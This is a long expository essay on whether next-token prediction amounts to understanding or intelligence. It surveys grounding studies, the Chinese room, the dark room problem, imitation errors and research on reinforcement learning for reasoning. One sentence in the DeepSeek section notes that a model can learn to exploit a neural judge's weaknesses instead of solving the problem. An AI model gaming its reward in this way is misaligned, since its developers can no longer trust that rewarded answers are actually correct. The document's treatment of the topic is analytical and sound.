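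Another reply is that people can refer to things they have had no contact with. Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him, but they can refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to people who did. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in the same way, because they learn from that community's writing. The argument depends on whether a model can count as a member of the community. A person who picks up Peano's name already knows what it is to talk about someone, whereas the octopus has only ever predicted messages.

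In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what would connect a model's internal states to the world. They draw on theories in which a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. For example, the needle of a car's fuel gauge normally varies with the fuel, and a mechanic fitted it for that purpose, so when it sticks at "full" we can say it is wrong. Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can give a model's states a similar function, and that neither images nor a body is necessary.

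This clearly explains how a system without senses could represent the world, and how it could be mistaken. But human feedback rewards answers that people believe are right. If the raters share a false belief, training may favour an internal state that tracks their opinion instead of the facts. Pretraining has a similar weakness, because the best prediction of what comes next can be a common error.

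### What text leaves out

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. They covered six senses, movements of five parts of the body, and seven general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. One question was how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it. The researchers gave the same instructions to four models, two trained only on text and two also trained on images.

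GPT-3.5 was trained only on text, but its ratings of how pleasant words are correlated at 0.90 with average human ratings. Agreement was generally weaker for sensory features and weakest for movement. The researchers also compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

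| Model | Trained on | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the features that people associate most with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. We would expect this if the images helped, but Xu and colleagues caution that they could not isolate the effect, because the companies had published little about how they trained the models, which may have differed in many other ways. Training on images did not bring Gemini up to the level of human agreement on any sense, including sight.

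These results suggest that ordinary text teaches a model something about human concepts, but not all the associations people have with them. The results can't settle whether a model's words refer to anything, because even a perfect score would show only that the model knew how people rate words. A person born without a sense of smell might also rate "flower" unusually but still know what a flower is.

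Some of the gap may come from how researchers get ratings from the models. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes another study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. If the improvement extends to words outside the fine-tuning set, the models probably already had some of the information but did not use it when asked for ratings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the related question of how much information about sensory experience language contains.

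Newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts, repeated them with 21 models, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. But the researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses and movement, internal states and social life. A model may therefore represent such things without mentioning them as people do.

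Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study meaning in Bender and Koller's own sense, as what a speaker intends. They divide the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

uncertainty given the words = uncertainty given the words and the context + what the context adds

Suppose that half of the customers who ask a café for "the usual" want tea and half want coffee. The words alone leave one bit of uncertainty about the order. A waiter who recognises the customer knows which drink to bring, so the context supplies that bit. A program given only the words cannot be right more than half the time, however much text it was trained on.

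Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out pronouns, and did so in a fifth of these lines. The task was to work out from a model's internal states which pronoun the speaker meant. Under the theory, the highest possible accuracy was about 94%. A simple rule, which used the pronoun when there was one and otherwise guessed "I", reached 85%, and the models did hardly any better.

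A Chinese speaker who read the same lines without watching the programmes would face the same ceiling. The theorem therefore describes how what a speaker leaves unsaid limits any reader. It does not show that a machine fails to understand the words it has. The six models tested were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think larger ones might come closer to the ceiling.

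### What happened to the prediction

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the story to predict that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. That prediction has held up poorly for language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests and have matched or exceeded people on tests in advanced mathematics and graduate-level science. Bender and Koller had also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave answers such as seven and ten, and they suggested that the sum was beyond "any pure LM". Within a few years, models with only pretraining could do much harder arithmetic.

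The story misled partly because the octopus had only two people's small talk to learn from. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant, which is true for the problem of left and right. But more text would help a great deal with the bear, because somebody on the internet has written about fending off bears. They also argue that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. But it might instead learn general patterns from text and apply them to new cases.

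In his 2022 essay, Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA said the bottle had broken. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA chose the violin. The fragile object came second in one sentence and first in the other, so LaMDA could not have answered both correctly by always choosing the object in the same position. He picked the two exchanges himself, but they illustrate how a model can learn some everyday physics from descriptions.

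The success of today's chatbots doesn't settle whether text alone can teach meaning, however, because developers also train them on human judgments of their answers, and many of them on images. Bender and Koller had said that such data could teach a model some meaning. Cheng and Cotterell think that its use makes the original scepticism look prescient in some respects.

Experts were divided even before the newest models appeared. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that informed people can disagree about how much grounding matters even in humans, and she recommends measuring whether grounded and ungrounded representations differ.

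### Can behaviour prove understanding?

Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2022 that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Nobody has said how to distinguish real understanding from fake in a model that passed every test anyone could devise, so he proposes that we stop talking about the fake kind.

The philosopher John Searle had described a possible case of it in 1980. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese receives questions in Chinese, follows a library of rule books, and sends out replies that seem sensible. Searle held that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese, just as a person can understand a sentence that none of her neurons understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and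 work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know what the replies meant. But the man can tell us only what *he* understands, and if following the memorised rules amounts to a second mind, he may be unaware of it.

Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail, so observations can count against them. Searle grants that the room passes, so Agüera y Arcas's complaint about falsifiability applies more strongly to him. Searle's side can answer that we know from our own experience what it is like to hear a language we understand and one we don't. This difference is real even if an outsider can't detect it, just as a completely paralysed patient may be in pain without any visible sign. That is a good reason not to treat behaviour as conclusive evidence about conscious experience. The prediction thesis is about intelligence, though, and it is less clear that a system could lack intelligence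 while solving every problem we gave it.

Block's machine, a giant table of replies to every possible conversation, is a harder case for the thesis. No one could build it, because at Shannon's rate of roughly one bit per letter there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible English texts of 1,000 letters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models are not such tables. Millière and Buckner point out that these models memorise some passages but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that was not in their training data.

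But Block needed only to show that two systems could give the same replies even if only one of them was working anything out. A test of generalisation would expose any lookup table we could build, but not one that covered every conversation, because no test could include a conversation it lacked.

Agüera y Arcas's best answer is that we already judge people by what they do. A teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions without examining the pupil's neurons. Block's side can reply that the teacher relies on knowing roughly how pupils work. If she found out that the pupil had memorised the answer sheet, she would change her mind about the pupil's understanding, even though the pupil's marks stayed the same.

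This also shows that a claim about fake understanding can be testable. Researchers can look inside a system, as they did with the taxi networks. Millière and Buckner recommend combining new, carefully controlled questions with experiments that change a model's internal states. This could show whether a model has memorised an answer or worked it out, but it would not settle Searle's question about experience.

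If intelligence is simply prediction, then Block's machine is intelligent, because it always has a sensible continuation ready. Agüera y Arcas could deny this by requiring a predictor to produce its answers from something far smaller than a list of every case. That requirement is reasonable, and language models largely meet it. But intelligence would then be a particular way of predicting, so a system's predictions alone could not prove that it was intelligent.

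## The dark room problem: why a predictor would do anything

Block's machine does nothing until somebody speaks to it. People and animals act unprompted, and anyone who explains minds by prediction has to say why. If a mind aims only to avoid wrong predictions, it should look for a place where nothing happens. In a dark, silent room, a person could predict almost every sensation. Yet most people would be bored there within hours and desperate to leave within days. Philosophers and psychologists call this the dark room problem.

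### Surprise and free energy

The problem arises for predictive processing, which treats the brain as a predictor of its own sensations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea to all living things with his free-energy principle, under which organisms survive by keeping their surprise low. Surprise here means the log loss of the organism's model on its sensory input. In active inference, organisms also lower surprise by acting.

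An organism cannot easily calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up how probable the sensation is under every possible cause. It can calculate free energy from its current guess about the cause:

free energy = surprise + error in the guess about the cause

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Suppose a woman sees a dark shape on a path where cats and rubbish bags are equally common. A cat would look like that 60% of the time and a bag 20%, so the shape has a probability of 40% and a surprise of 1.32 bits. If she stays undecided between the two, her free energy is 1.53 bits. If she raises the probability of a cat to 75%, as Bayes' rule requires, her free energy falls to 1.32 bits. Further thought cannot lower it, so to reduce it any more she has to act, for example by walking on, and see something else.

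### An agent that expects light

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the sensations. The signals in a dark room hardly vary, but an animal built to expect food, warmth and light will still find them improbable and leave.

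Suppose an agent always gives light a probability of 0.9. Its surprise is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, in the light and −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, in the dark. An agent with different expectations would prefer a different room:

| Probability the agent gives to light | Surprise in the light | Surprise in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |

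The agent in the last row is like the cave-dwelling animals that Friston mentions, for which a dark room is home.

This solves the problem as critics first posed it. But the first agent does not try to make its forecast accurate. If it spent 10% of its time in the dark, as its model predicts, its average surprise would be 0.47 bits, about three times its average if it always stayed in the light. To minimise surprise, it has to seek the more probable state all the time, as if it wanted light.

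### Where the 0.9 comes from

The agent cannot have learned the 0.9 probability of light from experience in the ordinary way, because it would then unlearn it in the dark. Suppose it estimates the probability by counting hours, starting as if it had seen nine hours of light and one of darkness. After eight hours in the dark, its estimate is 9/18, or 0.5, and it has no preference between light and dark. After 80 hours, the estimate is 9/90, or 0.1. Staying in the dark now produces only 0.15 bits of surprise per hour, while going out into the light would produce 3.3.

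The expectation therefore has to resist evidence, and in Friston's account animals get such expectations from evolution. He regards natural selection as another way of minimising free energy, one that tests whole organisms as models of the world. In that broad sense the species has learned the 0.9, even though the individual has not. But selection does not favour a prediction merely for matching how often something happens. A person in a famine may feel hungry nearly every day, and a forecaster who learned from those days would predict more hunger. The body does better to keep "expecting" to be fed, because that expectation, though a poor forecast, works well as a goal and drives the search for food.

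Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, objects that Friston and colleagues can fit very different behaviour to the principle by changing the model. He imagines three robots that film a football match and act to reduce surprise. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first models images as made of blobs and does nothing. The second models them as textured surfaces and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The third has a model that covers football and animals, so it recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

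The philosopher Andy Clark answers that selection would remove the robots with useless models. He still doubts that free energy determines what job the robots have to do, or how long to judge them for. Friston maintains that each environment has a single best inhabitant, the one with the lowest average free energy. Clark points out that many kinds of animal share a woodland, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the best. An owl and a beetle can both thrive there with different expectations, so the environment alone does not determine what an animal will seek.

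### Can prediction explain any behaviour?

Sun and Firestone objected in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that explanations of this kind are either false or trivial. If we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds, then no behaviour could count against the theory. They compared this to an earlier dispute about reinforcement. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and said that people who talk to themselves when alone are reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that reinforcement explains nothing if we can find it behind everything a person does.

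Critics also reject the obvious answer that hunger would drive us out of the room, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. It gets steadily worse until the person dies. A thirsty person who has predicted a drink can remove the prediction error by drinking, but it takes less effort to predict that she will stay thirsty. Ordinary psychology avoids this problem because it separates her belief that water quenches thirst from her desire to quench it, while predictive processing uses one kind of state for both. If its defenders make the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise, they have to explain how people manage to fast.

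In one of the two replies the journal published, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that organisms have "optimistic predictions" and hold some of them with more confidence, or precision, than others. For example, a girl who thinks of herself as good at maths expects a mark of 90 and gets 50. If her expectation has three times the weight of the evidence, she expects 80 next time and may study to reach it. If the evidence has three times the weight of her expectation, she expects 60 and has in effect given up the goal. On this view, a hunger striker temporarily gives a political expectation more precision than a bodily one.

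Precision makes the theory clearer, but we need to measure it independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. If we infer that the hunger striker's political expectation had more precision only because he did not eat, we have just redescribed his behaviour. Van de Cruys and colleagues have better evidence from placebo experiments, in which researchers first change how confidently people expect relief and then find that the placebo's effect changes too. But pain relief is not an action, so these experiments do not show that expectations also explain why people give to charity.

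*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, relies more on curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period should find out about the world now, even if exploring surprises it at first. The paper's formula, expected free energy, therefore includes a term for the information an action is expected to bring, which is zero for staying in a familiar dark room. If a mouse thinks a passage is equally likely to lead to food or to nothing, the expected information from looking down it is one bit. If the mouse is already 99% sure of the answer, it is only 0.08 bits.

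This explains exploration well, but not why people seek familiar pleasures, which bring no new information. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone give the example of people who replay a favourite song. They also mention a dying patient who finally takes an exciting trip despite having little future left to predict, and ask how long a period the agent should consider, since "the long term" could be a day or a lifetime.

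Klein (2020) points out in *Predictive Processing*, an archived but unpublished letter, that long-run accuracy is also of little use to an animal being chased by a lion. In standard versions of the theory, the brain's lower levels send only errors upwards. If you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room, a signal that only marks the prediction as wrong does not identify the elephant. With yes-or-no feedback, it takes about ten guesses to pick out one possibility among a thousand. A more detailed error signal would be faster, but it would have to carry about as much information as a description of the elephant.

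Sun and Firestone answer the appeal to optimism by imagining a more comfortable dark room. A drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal, so all the body's predictions come true. Most people would still leave. A defender of the theory can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but a hermit's optimistic predictions would be about solitude, so we can tell which predictions are optimistic only if we already know what each person wants.

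Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. A man who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may leave most of his cash at home. If people act to make their predictions come true, his prediction should make him drink more. A defender might say that the man also predicts, with greater precision, that he will stay sober. But then one of his predictions works like a belief and the other like a desire, so the theory still needs the distinction between belief and desire that it was meant to remove.

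Seth and colleagues respond to the charge of triviality by saying that the free-energy principle is a framework for generating testable models, not a testable hypothesis. That is a fair defence of a research programme, since researchers can still test the models. It helps less with the claim that intelligence *is* prediction, because a framework that fits every behaviour gives us no reason to believe that claim over its rivals.

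### Predicting one's own survival

Agüera y Arcas also counts an organism's own actions among the things it predicts, so the same objection applies to him. For any rule a bacterium might follow in choosing when to swim and when to tumble, we can write down a joint probability distribution that gives high probability to the moves that rule produces. Calling the bacterium's behaviour prediction in this sense therefore rules nothing out. The claim rules out more if the bacterium's model must also be compact and work in new conditions, which he argues natural selection favours. But a good model could still serve many different goals, as Wiener's predictor could.

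He explains the goals by selection, which keeps whatever predicts its own survival. In his second chapter, published by Antikythera, he admits that this is "something like a tautology". Dead things do not model anything, and living things have models that correctly predict their own survival, so staying alive is "good" for them. Friston defends his own principle similarly, by comparing it to fitness in biology.

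A tautology of this kind can still be part of a useful explanation. "The fittest survive" is nearly true by definition, but a biologist can measure the beaks of finches before a drought and predict which birds will live. Someone applying Agüera y Arcas's account could likewise measure how different strains of bacteria respond to sugar, then predict which strain will take over a dish. The measured responses and the conditions in the dish would explain the result.

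Selection also does not always favour survival. Agüera y Arcas concedes in a note that bees sacrifice themselves to defend the hive, and that octopuses, which breed in a single season and do not raise their young, face no pressure to survive afterwards. A bee that stings an intruder and dies has not acted on a successful prediction of its own survival. Selection favours whatever helps an animal or its relatives leave descendants, whether or not the animal itself survives.

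He also argues that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated, because organisms have models only for their own purposes. That may well explain why an animal notices some things and ignores others, but a wolf and a rabbit, with different purposes, can still make exactly the same prediction about which way the rabbit will run.

### Language models and the missing loop

Evolution did not give language models their goals, so we need to ask what would make one act. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already fit active inference in most respects. It compares pretraining to perception, because both improve a model of the world by reducing prediction error. It also argues that language models are not purely passive, because people carry out plans they write, other programs use their output, and some of their text ends up on the web.

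Living things perceive the effects of their actions almost at once. In 2023 a language model mostly did not, because companies trained a new generation only about once a year and what a model had done since the last one rarely affected the training. Kulveit and colleagues called this gap the main remaining difference, and expected developers to close it in one or more of three ways:

1. Text written by one model enters the training data of the next.
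2. Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and people's responses.

They predicted that, as the loop tightened, models would become more aware of themselves and start to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

The second prediction does not follow from ordinary pretraining, even when a model's outputs affect later training data. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people that dinner is at six, they start eating at six, and they write about it online. The next model will find that text easier to predict. But pretraining adjusts the new model to fit the text. It does not strengthen the earlier advice because the advice made later text more predictable. For a drive to change the world to develop, something would have to favour outputs for having that effect. Copying a model's text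 into later training data might do this over many generations, but that would again add selection to prediction.

Tool-using agents have since closed the faster part of the loop. A coding agent can edit a program, run its tests, read the error messages and edit again within a minute. Kulveit and colleagues regarded web search and learning within a conversation as minimal versions of this fast feedback. The slower part is only partly closed, because the model's weights normally stay fixed during use. What it learns in one task affects the next only if software saves a note or developers include the record in later training. Continuous learning, the tightest of the three routes, does not appear to be standard practice.

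The coding agent can now perceive what its actions do, but this does not explain why it repairs the program. Suppose it gives the tests a 95% chance of failing if it leaves the program alone, and a 30% chance of passing after its best repair. If it leaves the program alone and the tests fail, its surprise is 0.07 bits. If it makes the repair and the tests pass, its surprise is 1.7 bits. It could bring its surprise even closer to zero by repeatedly running a command whose output it already knows, which would be its dark room. An active inference theorist can say that the agent optimistically "expects" the tests to pass, but then the agent has two probabilities for the same event. The 30% is its forecast, and the higher, optimistic probability represents what its user asked for and what its developers trained it to pursue.

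## From predicting actions to choosing them

Developers could try to build a useful agent without giving it a goal of its own. They would train a model to predict what an expert does, then let it take the actions it predicts. If the expert repairs programs, an accurate model should repair programs too. A language model with only pretraining works in much the same way, because it writes what a person would probably write next.

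### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example with two boxes to show how this can go wrong. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many of these rounds without the information the expert had.

The model forecasts the expert's choice correctly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert picks box 2, the model correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 2.

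When the model takes the expert's place, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, perhaps box 2. The chosen box held the prize in every round the model learned from, so it now predicts with certainty that box 2 holds the prize, although the correct probability is still 1/2. It would have made the same mistake about box 1 if it had picked that box.

The expert's choice was evidence because the position of the prize caused it. The prize had no influence on the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is for the model to treat its own action as an intervention, which means updating its beliefs on what it observes but not on the fact that it acted:

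P(prize, if the expert chose box 2) = 1

P(prize, if the model chose box 2) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The two terms in the second line stand for the two possible arrangements. A model that follows this rule learns only from the effects of its actions. The rule depends on what causes what. If an assistant always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the choice really would determine where the prize was.

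The error can persist despite evidence against it. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table shows the probability an imitator assigns to machine 3 being the best when it plays machine 3 once and wins nothing.

| Stage | Treats its play as evidence | Treats its play as an intervention |
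|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

The first imitator has just lost on machine 3, yet it now rates that machine higher than it did at the start. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. The imitators that treated their plays as evidence settled on the best machine in one run and on a poor one in two, while the others found the best machine in all three.

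Language models can make the same error, because people often write with knowledge that the model lacks. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the restaurant serves tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually read the menu. If the model treats its own sentence as coming from such a person, it will take its own guess as evidence about the menu. The effect should be small when the conversation contains plenty of other information, such as the menu.

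Ortega and colleagues propose training the error out through "counterfactual teaching". The learner predicts the expert's move, then makes its own and observes the result. The expert reveals the move he would have made there, and the training algorithm penalises the learner by its log loss on that move. This requires an expert who can respond during training, because recorded demonstrations don't show what would have followed a different move. In 2021 the researchers considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

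A defender of the prediction thesis can fairly call the model's certainty a bad prediction, since a model trained on the results of its own choices would learn to assign a probability of 1/2. But its preference for the prize would still come from the expert. If the expert had wanted frogs instead, the model would have learned to look for frogs.

### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised a different worry in talks from 2023 onwards. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that models that produce output one token at a time cannot be reliable over many steps.

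Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a related point about unsupervised agents in *Transforming Agency*. A person in a conversation can notice a model's wrong answer and ignore it, but when an agent works unsupervised, its mistakes can build up. For example, a model that is 98% accurate at baking could end up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster. A model that got every step wrong in one task out of 100, and every step right in the others, would also have a 1% error rate, but it would complete 99% of its tasks. Clustering can also make things worse. One wrong turn may take a model into a situation unlike anything in its training, as happened to some of the taxi networks, or the model may base its next guess on a bad one.

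LeCun's argument also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Even imperfect correction makes a large difference:

| Share of errors the model corrects | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The 1% figure cannot apply to every token. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model whose solutions to competition problems averaged about 6,500 tokens. It solved 19% of the problems. If each token had carried a 1% chance of ruining the solution, the model would have solved almost none. Most tokens in a solution are easy or unimportant, and a model can sometimes recover from a bad one.

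Agents now complete tasks that would be nearly impossible if LeCun's assumptions held and the error rate were 1%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If such a task took 1,000 steps, succeeding half the time would mean an uncorrected error rate of about 0.07% per step.

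This result doesn't show whether the model makes few mistakes or corrects many. Mistakes are easier to correct in software tasks, because tests and error messages help reveal what went wrong. An agent negotiating a contract may get no such signal. LeCun was right that longer tasks offer more chances to fail, but his arithmetic doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of task a token predictor can complete.

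### From likely text to rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning favours text that receives a reward, which may differ from the likely text that pretraining favours. If 70% of writers answer a question wrongly, all in the same way, and 30% answer it correctly, a model minimises its log loss on their answers by giving the correct one a probability of 30%. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's expected reward equals its probability of answering correctly, so the best probability is 100%.

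The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Starting from a pretrained model, its researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. A program rewards each solution for a correct final answer and for following the required format.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
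4. It raises the probability of solutions with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and all follow the format, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the comparison provides no training signal. The model therefore has to produce some correct solutions before the reward can make them more frequent.

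R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a stage of training in which researchers gave it no worked solutions. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. In one solution, it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over an equation. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and the competition has only 30 problems a year, but the gain is far too large to be chance.

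R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added more training stages, including one on examples of readable reasoning. They also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems. What a model learns depends on what the developers check, and a model can learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses instead of solving the problem.

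R1-Zero became better at mathematics because the reward favoured correct answers. Agüera y Arcas could describe this progress as learning to predict that it would answer correctly, since he counts a system's own actions among the things it predicts. But a model that picks tokens according to its own probabilities predicts its own answers equally well before and after the training. At first, R1-Zero would have given its own correct answers a probability of about 16% and produced them about 16% of the time. Later, both figures would have been about 78%.

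### New ability, or better use of an old one?

The prediction thesis would gain some support if pretraining had already taught R1-Zero the mathematics and the reward only brought it out. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this is generally what happens.

Researchers compared pretrained base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reinforcement-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

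A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero.

| | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning helps models find solutions more efficiently but doesn't introduce new kinds of reasoning, which a model could gain by learning from a stronger model's output. They limited the conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might do more.

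*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replies that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. On the AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. By that measure, a trained model did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024.

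But luck doesn't explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. That is a tiny sample. Wen and colleagues used a larger one, but relied mainly on an AI model to judge the reasoning. They checked the model's reliability by hand, but a judge that had learned to write like a reasoning model might still be biased towards that style.

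*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The model must use arithmetic to reach a target number, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 as 2 × 3 + 7. After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen in training, but they still struggled with some deeply nested arrangements.

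The conditions for this kind of success are unclear. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems if earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the problems separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with other work, in which models learned to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, limited success at combining them, and accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

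Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "new" ability. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning creates abilities by making a model better at the small steps that make up a longer solution. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 3,000 attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% raises the success rate on the whole problem to 59%. Researchers who agree about what the model does could still disagree about whether to call this a new ability or better use of five old ones.

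Zhang and colleagues tried to find where in the text the improvement from reinforcement learning occurs. Their base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

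The result suggests that the base model could already write most of a good solution. The trained model may still have contributed a lot, since 4% of a 6,200-token solution is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything after it. When the researchers used the base model's preferred token at the same places instead, they got only 14.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model did better when it favoured the solutions to which it already assigned the highest probability. If one solution is twice as probable as another, their method is designed to make it 16 times as probable. This improved results on an easier benchmark by about two to four percentage points but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. On hard problems, at least for these small models, the most probable solution was often wrong.

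These findings fit neither extreme well. Pretraining seems to supply much of the knowledge that reinforcement learning uses, and some models trained this way may do little that their base models could not. But if a base model finds the right answer once in 256 attempts, someone still has to work out which answer is right. Reinforcement learning can train the model to do part of this selection itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute fundamental and unresolved, and notes that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, makes it harder to settle.

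### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objected in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining teaches a language model to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that next-token prediction is not a real goal because it does not involve changing the world, and that without a goal, no action is better than another.

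A model trained on recipes can predict that the next instruction is to put the cake in the oven for 40 minutes, which is a prediction about what the writer will say. A prediction of how the cake will look after 40 minutes in a particular oven is about the world, and baking the cake can show that it is wrong.

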